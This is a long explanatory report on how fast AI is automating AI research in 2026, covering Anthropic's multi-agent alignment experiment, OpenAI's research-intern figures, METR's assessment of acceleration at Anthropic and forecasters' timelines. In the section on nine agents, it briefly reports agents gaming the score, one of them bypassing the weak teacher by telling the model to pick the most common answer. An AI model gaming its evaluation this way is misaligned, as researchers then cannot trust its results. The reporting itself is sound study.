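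In March 2026, *Nature* published an account of the project, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Its most useful result for forecasting is that the system's papers scored higher when it ran on newer language models. However, an automated reviewer gave those scores. In the 2024 work, such a reviewer predicted conference decisions with a balanced accuracy of 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers and 50% for guessing. Its judgment is therefore about as good as one person's opinion, which is a poor way to tell an important paper from a competent one.

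### Nine agents on one research problem

A stronger example from 2026 combines AlphaEvolve's reliance on a score with some of the AI Scientist's freedom. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic describes giving nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training examples for a stronger one, and the aim is for the stronger model to learn more than its flawed teacher knows. The problem stands in for people supervising models more capable than they are. Researchers measure success by how much of the gap between the two models the student recovers:

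gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (best possible − teacher),

where "best possible" is the strong model's score after training on correct labels.

Two human researchers spent seven days on methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum and built on one another's code. After five more days and about 800 hours of combined agent work, they had recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. No person chose the methods, but Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction because agents without one soon converged on similar ideas. The repeated runs in MLE-bench also converged in this way.

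It is less clear how well the discovery carried over to other tasks. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on new mathematics problems but only 47% on new coding problems. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method in training Claude Sonnet 4 on its production systems. Some agents also exploited the scoring. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the teacher.

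The agents had therefore done most of a research project, from hypothesis to result, far better than two specialists had managed in a week. People still picked the question and the measure of success, and had to notice when an agent raised the score without solving the problem. Each experiment also needed little computing power because the models were small. At the scale of a company's main training runs, agents could not try hundreds of ideas and keep whichever worked.

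### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has set target dates for handing more of the research process to AI. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). In a post on X the same day, Altman described these as internal goals and added, "We may totally fail at this goal". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, defined the 2028 researcher as a system that could complete larger research projects autonomously.

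On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced it had reached the first goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It repeats the March 2028 date and reports "strong progress" towards it.

That definition has no success rate in it, so whether OpenAI met the goal depends on how often an intern may fail. For the six months before September, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. A second report of the same name, which OpenAI published on 18 November, contains newer success rates. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*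 (2026) gives these figures for tasks that researchers had delegated:

| Time a human would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent that fails about two-thirds of day-long tasks can still be useful, since it is cheap to run and works overnight. But "a few days" is the length of the longest tasks it sometimes completes, which readers could easily mistake for the length it usually completes.

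METR's formula can be used to convert these percentages into rough time horizons. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon for OpenAI's own work therefore grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have grown 3.9-fold. The October figures also give an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's comparison with METR's scale.

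Two points on each curve are too few to show whether real research is falling further behind the benchmarks. The Rundown AI also notes that the mix of tasks changed. The models improved less than the table suggests if researchers learned which tasks to hand over, and more if they handed over more ambitious ones.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. These results fit poorly with a simple division between code that AI can write and decisions that it can't make, because agents usually failed at inference code even though it is fairly easy to test for speed and correct output. The difficulty may come from large, specialised systems with unwritten rules, which also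 caused problems for agents in METR's trial with open-source developers.

OpenAI's evidence on how research topics are chosen is mostly about how people use agents. When the company sorted its researchers' agent use by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced in August. Planning needs far fewer words than code, so that fraction is a poor measure of how much agents influence plans. OpenAI states more directly that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

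By November this division had become less clear. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and improving it is among the most valuable research a company does. One researcher told OpenAI they had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last. If the researchers' account of Codex is right, agents have contributed ideas as well as labour to a frontier model, although it is unclear from "helped generate" how much they contributed.

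### Tasks that call for judgement

METR tried to test research judgement directly in its 20 November update. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The task resembles the first step of much AI research. A good evaluation must measure something that matters, be neither trivial nor impossible for the next generation of models, and leave no easy way to cheat. Its designer often cannot tell whether it is good until someone builds and uses it.

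METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A borderline design is presumably a reasonable proposal that METR still would not spend its own time building.

The second task asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. METR had already included a conceptual reasoning test, based on a set of rated arguments, among the five tasks in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Scoring arguments separates judgement from the labour of research, since it involves no coding or experiments. A weakness of this measure is that the standard is other people's opinion, so a model can lose marks for weighing considerations differently as well as for reasoning badly.

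The same weakness shows up in less artificial work. In June, METR (2026) tested another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. On a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

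### Why judgement lags behind

The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning, the source of most recent gains in coding and mathematics, needs many scored attempts. If a set of tests runs in one minute, a single machine can score about 10,000 attempts in a week. A research direction that takes three months to test yields four results a year, and each result also depends on luck, funding and the researchers' skill.

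Human ratings are a faster substitute, and Cotra's recipe relies on them for this kind of work. A rater can grade a research proposal in an hour without waiting for the research. But this rewards proposals for looking promising to the rater rather than for being right. These qualities differ most where raters are unsure, and the weak agreement between conference reviewers suggests that such uncertainty is common in machine learning.

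This account fits the broad pattern. It explains why AlphaEvolve could find a better algorithm than anyone had in 56 years, while the AI Scientist, which had no such score, produced a workshop paper. It fits less well with the failures on inference code, and it was proposed after the gap had appeared. A better test would be to train one model on quickly scored research decisions and a similar model on ordinary coding.

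Chan and colleagues cite a study that comes close to the first half of that experiment. In it, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks. On pairs of ideas from language research, the trained model was right 64.4% of the time. Human experts were right 48.9% of the time, and they and the models of the day without this training did no better than chance. Wen and colleagues made a question of taste checkable by collecting ideas whose results were already known. Choosing between two given ideas is a much narrower task than coming up with a good one, but it is part of what a research lead does.

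### Whether the gap will last

People who expect the gap to last point out that the fastest measured progress is on tasks with clear goals. Epoch AI was cautious about other kinds of work for this reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has the same limit, since it found faster improvement on well-specified tasks. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. If agents' judgement improves slowly, they could produce ever more experiments, but the same few people would have to interpret the results, which would limit the pace of research.

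When AI systems produce more research, there is also more to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions of the proofs. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, whereas a mistaken claim about why a training method works could survive for months and mislead researchers who build on it.

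The opposing view is that judgement is improving too, and lags only because it started from a lower level. Evaluation designs went from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year, and OpenAI's researchers began crediting an agent with pretraining insights between one model and the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottleneck ahead. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, which then develops better AI itself. On this view, a constant lag would delay automation by about a year but not prevent it.

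Agents may also need less judgement than people. A human researcher with time for five experiments has to choose them well. Anthropic's nine agents could try many ideas and keep the ones that scored best, and AlphaEvolve works almost entirely this way. Cheap labour makes up for poor judgement when experiments are also cheap. The largest training runs cost far too much for this approach, so companies test ideas on small models first and have to guess which will still work at full size. Anthropic's method recovered nearly all of the gap between two small models but made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

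The evidence so far suggests that the gap is persisting while performance improves on both sides of it. One year of ratings from METR's staff is too little to predict when models will choose research directions as well as people do, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. OpenAI's target for March 2028 will be a harder test than the intern was if the company keeps to Pachocki's definition, because a system that completes large research projects autonomously has to decide which small-scale results to trust before anyone pays for the large run.

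## The 2026 assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, between 12 August and 29 October 2026, examining whether AI was helping the company improve its models faster. OpenAI's success rates don't measure this, only how often agents finish the work that researchers give them. In its assessment of 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI was now responsible for most of the speed-up.

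### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also shared its forecasts for a future model and analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. It did not pay METR, but it gave the team free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

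Some of the scores came from models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR learned when each of these models had become available to most employees, so it could put them on the same timeline as the public ones. The date matters because a model starts helping with research when staff get it, which may be long before customers do. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

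METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that the details could speed up other AI developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and the forecasts. METR could disclose that its findings depended on this evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

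Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests that METR's conclusion is wrong, but nobody outside can check it, and METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

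### The index behind the estimate

The main result that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. It uses item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare pupils who have sat different papers. The method gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, and looks for the values that best explain all the scores at once. In a common form of the method, a model's expected score is

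score = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(a − d))),

where a is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and k determines how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. METR's curve for time horizons has the same shape, but there the difficulty comes from how long people take, and here it comes from the models' own scores.

The index can compare models that took different benchmarks. If a few models have taken both an old, easy test and a new, hard one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, and models that took only one of the two can go on the same scale. The index can therefore track progress over several years, even though most benchmarks stop being useful sooner. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few scores connect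 it to Epoch's public data, so a model's AECI cannot be compared directly with its score on the public index.

Acceleration can be measured by fitting a line with one bend to the scores over time and dividing the slope after the bend by the slope before it. METR estimates this ratio at 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the recent trend on METR's graph as a rise of about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period, so at the recent pace Anthropic makes nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year.

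The interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis of the data. When METR varied its analytical choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also considered the redacted evidence in reaching its overall judgement of "around twice", and wrote that neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but described this figure, too, as substantially uncertain. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

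The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of total progress. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the acceleration is the extra 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI by itself would then have brought the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also derive this figure from METR's report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has made models improve 1.7 or 2 times as fast, it must have sped up the people who build them by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) made a rough estimate of this labour speedup the day after METR's report appeared. The labour speedup is the factor by which AI multiplies the work that human researchers get done in a given time. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

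She began by separating two sources of better models. One is more computing power for training. The other is what Anthropic has called compute multipliers, improvements in method that give the same capability for less training computation. Multiplying the two gives "effective compute", her measure of overall capability. Researchers can speed up only the multipliers, so any growth in effective compute that doesn't come from training compute has to come from them.

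If training compute and compute multipliers each double every year, effective compute grows fourfold a year. Progress at twice that pace would mean sixteenfold growth, or four doublings a year. Training compute would still provide one of them, so the multipliers would have to provide the other three, which is three times as many as before. If training compute had been growing only half as fast as the multipliers, the same reasoning would give 2.5 times. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widened to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain. Using only the 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, instead of the full doubling of pace, gives 2.05 to 2.4, near the bottom of her range.

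Finding compute multipliers takes experiments as well as people, and experiments use computing power too. Cotra assumed a simple relation that economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = L^w × K^(1 − w),

where L is labour, K is the computing power available for experiments, and w is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. If K goes on growing as it did before and output has to rise by a factor m, labour has to rise by m^(1/w). Cotra took labour and experiments to be equally important, so w is one half and the labour speedup is the square of m. Making multipliers arrive 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes a labour speedup of 4 to 9.

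Equal weights are convenient, but nobody has measured the true ones at Anthropic in public, and the answer changes a great deal with them.

| Weight of labour | Labour speedup if multipliers grow twice as fast | Labour speedup if they grow three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 16 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The weight of 0.55 comes from a model by Ryan Greenblatt, which *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) also uses. This weight hardly changes Cotra's range. But a researcher who thinks experiments matter much more than people has to believe either that AI has made Anthropic's staff at least ten times as fast or that something other than labour produced the acceleration.

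The last part of Cotra's argument is that research has diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new multiplier takes more work than the one before. In the past, companies kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more computers. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but hiring continues at about the old rate, so AI has to provide a growing labour speedup just to maintain the new pace.

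The size of this effect depends on how long the faster pace has lasted. Suppose research inputs used to double every year just to keep progress steady, and multipliers have now been arriving 2.5 times as fast for four months. Researchers have then gone through ten months' worth of ideas, over which inputs would normally have grown by a factor of 2^(10/12). Inputs have actually grown by only 2^(4/12), leaving a shortfall of 2^(6/12), or about 1.4. AI has to make up this shortfall through labour alone. With equal weights, that means squaring the shortfall, so the labour speedup has to double from 6.25 to 12.5. Different assumptions would give a smaller or larger correction. Cotra settled on a labour speedup of about 10 and wrote that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

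Cotra compared a tenfold labour speedup to giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes in the outside world. This is usually a larger gain than having ten times as many staff, since ten people rarely achieve ten times as much as one. She doubted that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic this much extra speed.

### What Anthropic's staff report

According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which she found surprisingly close to her own estimate of 10. The match is only weak support for her estimate, because her method can produce anything from about 3 to 39 before accounting for diminishing returns, depending on the weight given to labour.

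Staff reports of this kind have also been unreliable. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) also questioned the survey of how staff used Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the survey was small, offered only coarse answers and framed its questions badly, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The figure of 12 comes from informal reports, which are unlikely to be more rigorous than the survey.

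Still, the speedup would be small only if the staff were very wrong. If they overestimate threefold, twice the error in the 2025 trial, the true figure is 4, the bottom of Cotra's range with equal weights. A rise in self-reports over time would also suggest a real increase, even if every answer were inflated, provided that people exaggerated by about the same amount each time. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from the reports in this way, though they too warn that the answers may be too optimistic.

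The amount of code written is also a poor measure of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. As with the pull requests and GitHub commits discussed earlier, much of that increase may never turn into finished work. An estimate of labour speedup also has to cover thinking of experiments and interpreting them, as well as writing the code.

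### How firm the doubling is

The redactions are the most obvious reason for doubt. Readers can see the AECI result and METR's conclusion but not most of the reasoning that connects them, and Cotra notes that the reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI are missing. In METR's favour, its staff did not expect this answer. Mowshowitz was surprised at how surprised they were, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. When people change their minds after seeing private evidence, others learn something about that evidence. This is a good reason to take the doubling seriously, though it is much weaker support than the data would be.

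The estimate also depends on one company's index. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. It also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would instead make the combined data misleading. AECI's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and all of them test tasks with clear answers.

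METR's time horizons provide a rough check, since a steady rise in AECI corresponds to a steady doubling of the horizon. They show no obvious break in 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months in both January and November. Those figures cover public models from every company, and METR had trouble measuring the longest tasks, so they do not contradict a speed-up inside Anthropic. But they fit the estimate of 1.4 better than 1.9.

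The AECI trend is less clear from public models alone. Anthropic's Mythos models, which appeared in 2026, scored far higher than the Opus models before them, so the record could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. A larger model might cause such a jump without faster research. Mowshowitz considers this a fair reading of the public scores but thinks the internal models rule it out. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate to 1.9 from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published shortly before.

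dprkay replotted METR's graph in several ways and came to a view between the two. A jump at Mythos fits well if the slope afterwards is also steeper, by a factor of 1.63. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to allow time for researchers to make use of the new model, gives 1.69. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic's progress is now about twice as fast as before but was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. So the argument over the graph is mostly about whether the acceleration is closer to 1.6 or to 2, and about when it began. Hardly anyone who has looked at the internal scores thinks that progress has stayed at its old pace.

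Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder, partly because Anthropic was also hiring. Of the 11 researchers whom METR quoted, one named hiring as the biggest cause of faster progress and another named it as one of the two biggest. A third favoured an explanation published only as a "redacted non-AI factor". In its estimate, METR allows for other causes at the start of the acceleration but attributes most of the continued pace to AI. It also listed an unusually slow period before October 2025 as a reason it might have overestimated the acceleration.

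Tadepalli objects more specifically that if AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a sensible company will also buy more computing power to test them. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but the computing power for experiments may still have grown faster. If Anthropic increased labour and computing power for experiments by the same factor, output in the formula above would rise by that factor too, because the weights add up to one. Multipliers could then arrive 2.5 times as fast with a labour speedup of 2.5, instead of the 5.3 that Greenblatt's weights would otherwise require. Labour would account for 55% of this part of the acceleration, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

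An incentive to expand experiments does not prove that Anthropic expanded them this much. If it did so because AI had produced more to test, AI is still part of the cause. But the objection matters for Cotra's calculation, which assumes that the growth rate of experiment computing did not change. If that growth also sped up, the labour speedup could be far below 10, and the staff's estimate of 12 would be much too high.

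*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's November report should lower confidence in METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so its researchers should be benefiting too. Their use of coding agents had risen by about 900% since July, and code per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This would be a serious problem for METR's conclusion if running more experiments were the only way to speed up progress. In Cotra's model, however, computing power limits the number of experiments, and extra labour makes each one more valuable through better ideas and fewer mistakes. OpenAI's counts are compatible with that model, but they are equally compatible with agents producing large amounts of code that adds little to research.

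The evidence that research at Anthropic has accelerated is stronger than the evidence for any particular figure. AI is very likely one of the main causes by now, but its share of the acceleration could be well below 80%.

### Nearer automation and self-sustaining acceleration

METR's finding led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI R&D sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating by itself until it produces superintelligence, a process often called an intelligence explosion.

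AI is already better at research than Davidson had realized, and it is improving faster than he had realized. Both are reasons to expect automation sooner.

Without a faster supply of computers, progress accelerates only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner. Davidson divides this feedback into three links: more capable models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Suppose that doubling the compute multipliers lets AI do four times as much research work. In the formula from Cotra's calculation, with equal weights on labour and computing power and no change in computing power, total effort rises by the square root of four, or doubles. The next doubling of the multipliers then arrives sooner than the last one only if it needs less than twice as much effort. If ideas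 have become more than twice as hard to find, progress slows down even though AI is doing four times as much work.

Davidson changed his mind most about how much labour a given rise in capability produces. A moderate rise in the capability index seems to have brought a large rise in useful research work, larger than he had expected. He changed his mind only a little about how much capability a given amount of effort produces. Part of the recent speed-up came from progress being easier than expected, for instance through reinforcement learning, but that part is small if AI labour caused most of the speed-up.

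Computing power could become a bottleneck in the remaining link, from labour to effort. Davidson has seen some economists defend the strictest view, that labour and experiments are such poor substitutes that speeding up one without the other achieves almost nothing. The elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for ordinary software production would imply this. Davidson argues that a doubling of progress through labour alone rules such views out.

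He considers a milder version still plausible, in which labour helps a great deal at first and computing power becomes the limit later. He had always thought this form of the problem more likely, and a twofold speedup cannot test it. Some methods may also work only at large scale, so researchers would have to wait for bigger training runs to discover them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which Davidson counts as evidence against such limits. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so this finding is among the hardest for outsiders to judge.

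Tadepalli's objection weakens Davidson's argument, which assumes that labour sped up but the growth of computing power did not. If Anthropic also ran many more experiments, the past year does not show that labour alone can double the pace, and even the strict view remains consistent with the evidence. Figures for how much computing power Anthropic spent on experiments each month would help settle both disputes. Without them, the report is better evidence that automation is near than that it will set off an explosion. Davidson himself thinks the question of an explosion "could go either way", and expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if no further acceleration follows.

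### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic gives its own definition of dramatic acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it will handle dangerous capabilities. The company reaches the policy's threshold for automated R&D if it has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much "as one would see in two years at baseline".

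Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains the conditions attached to the doubling. Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with its fastest extended progress without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues. The policy also distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much lower bar by Cotra's calculation. The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects the doubling. Benchmark results appear only after the research behind them, so a company that waited for them would decide late.

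Anthropic was close to this threshold for months. Its public risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration suggested by its leading indicators at less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed it.

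On 2 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Four days later, Cotra interpreted METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, the company amended the filing to announce that it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace of progress and the capabilities it expected of future models, and specifically not on what it had observed from current ones.

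METR estimated that a doubling had probably already happened, whereas Anthropic's official position is that it expects one. The difference may come partly from the baseline, because the fastest progress Anthropic ever made without AI is a harder standard than the average progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Its statement is therefore good evidence of what it believes about the near future, but adds no new measurement.

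### A speed-up before full automation

Anthropic reached its threshold because of the pace of progress, not because a model could replace its researchers. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before the amended filing, Anthropic wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing all of its research staff. METR (2026) had tested the model in September and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D. In the November assessment, METR added that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Researchers had described "signs of life" that might lead to such contributions soon.

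In Cotra's 2022 story, research runs at its ordinary pace until Magma deploys Alex. At Anthropic, the pace rose while people still directed the work, which would be true even if the real speedup were 1.3x instead of 2x. This is closer to the gradual change she described as her main view.

The order of events matters for anyone who planned to wait for a model like Alex before treating research automation as urgent. In its May review, METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for not considering that the company's models might speed up R&D substantially before they could fully automate it. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low because its models could not fully automate R&D.

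## How the scenario's author and other forecasters have moved their dates

METR's assessment of Anthropic led several forecasters to expect automated research sooner, but most of their dates had already moved, and some had moved earlier at times and later at others. The forecasts are hard to compare because they refer to different milestones.

| Milestone | Who uses it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Near-full automation of AI R&D | Cotra, January 2026 | If the leading company fired all its technical staff, progress would slow by less than 25% |
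| Full automation of AI R&D | Greenblatt | Firing them would slow progress by only about 5% |
| AI research parity | Cotra and Greenblatt | Firing the human researchers would cost the company less than going back to the AI of 2020 |
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | The company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
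| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures Project | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

A company can reach parity while it is still far from full automation. Suppose that firing every researcher would cut its progress by 60%, and losing modern AI would cut it by 70%. The company has reached parity, but it still depends heavily on its researchers.

### Cotra's forecasts since 2022

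In a December 2024 forecasting survey, Cotra overestimated 2025 scores on almost every benchmark and badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. She expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion. The starting figure may have been too low. If it was $6.4 billion, as a friend of hers estimated, her predicted growth rate would have given about $24 billion, which is closer but still too low.

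Her predictions of 14 January 2026 mostly extended existing trends. For example, the public Epoch Capabilities Index stood at 154 and was rising by 15.5 points a year, so she forecast 169 for the end of the year. She also gave a 10% chance that AI R&D would be almost fully automated by then. At the time, she thought that progress would almost stop if a company fired its technical staff and left the work to AI, so near-full automation within a year would have been a very large change. She thought it most likely that nothing too extreme would happen.

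Several other forecasters, including some who generally expected faster progress than she did, told her that 10% seemed high. By March, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, she thought the figure was about right again. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that automation was much more likely within three or five years than in 2026, because models still seemed worse than people at research judgement and creativity. But for the first time she saw no solid trend that would rule it out in the near future.

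Part of Cotra's reasoning was that people can usually split long software projects into shorter pieces, so an agent that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might manage a project of almost any size by giving the pieces to other agents. She doubted that this would work completely, because splitting a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

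Her median dates from that spring were early 2030 for AI research parity and mid-2032 for a broader milestone that includes physical work such as making chips and building data centres, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post by Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation. Her 2022 median for transformative AI was about 2040. The ten-year difference between that date and her parity date mostly reflects a real change of mind, but some of it may come from the change of milestone, since parity does not require AI to make progress many times faster.

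In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Cotra wrote that the naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She called the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Her one-year figure is conditional, so it isn't a new median forecast. Davidson thinks the acceleration may or may not compound.

### The time-horizon forecast and its outcome

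One of Cotra's January predictions, which can now be checked against METR's measurements, was about the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40.

The longest measured horizon in January was Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes. Two doublings in a year would have raised it to about 19 hours. Horizons had historically grown slightly more slowly than that, but recent growth seemed faster, so she raised her estimate to 24 hours.

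Opus 4.6 then reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. In March, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December. She guessed that by then their true horizon on METR's kind of software task would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That is 0.17 doublings above Cotra's January median, or less than three weeks of progress at the current pace. By these measurements, her January forecast was more accurate than her later correction.

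The odd thing is that she was about right in March about the pace. Going from 12 hours in early February to 100 hours at the end of December takes 3.1 doublings, one every three and a half months. METR's doubling time in November was 3.6 months. At that rate, 12 hours in February should have become

12 × 2^(9.5 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 75 hours

by 20 November, nearly three times what METR found.

The two figures were measured on different tasks, which probably explains much of the discrepancy. METR's new tasks may be harder for AI than older tasks of the same length. The February figure was also very uncertain and may have been too high. Or progress between February and November may have been slower than the overall trend.

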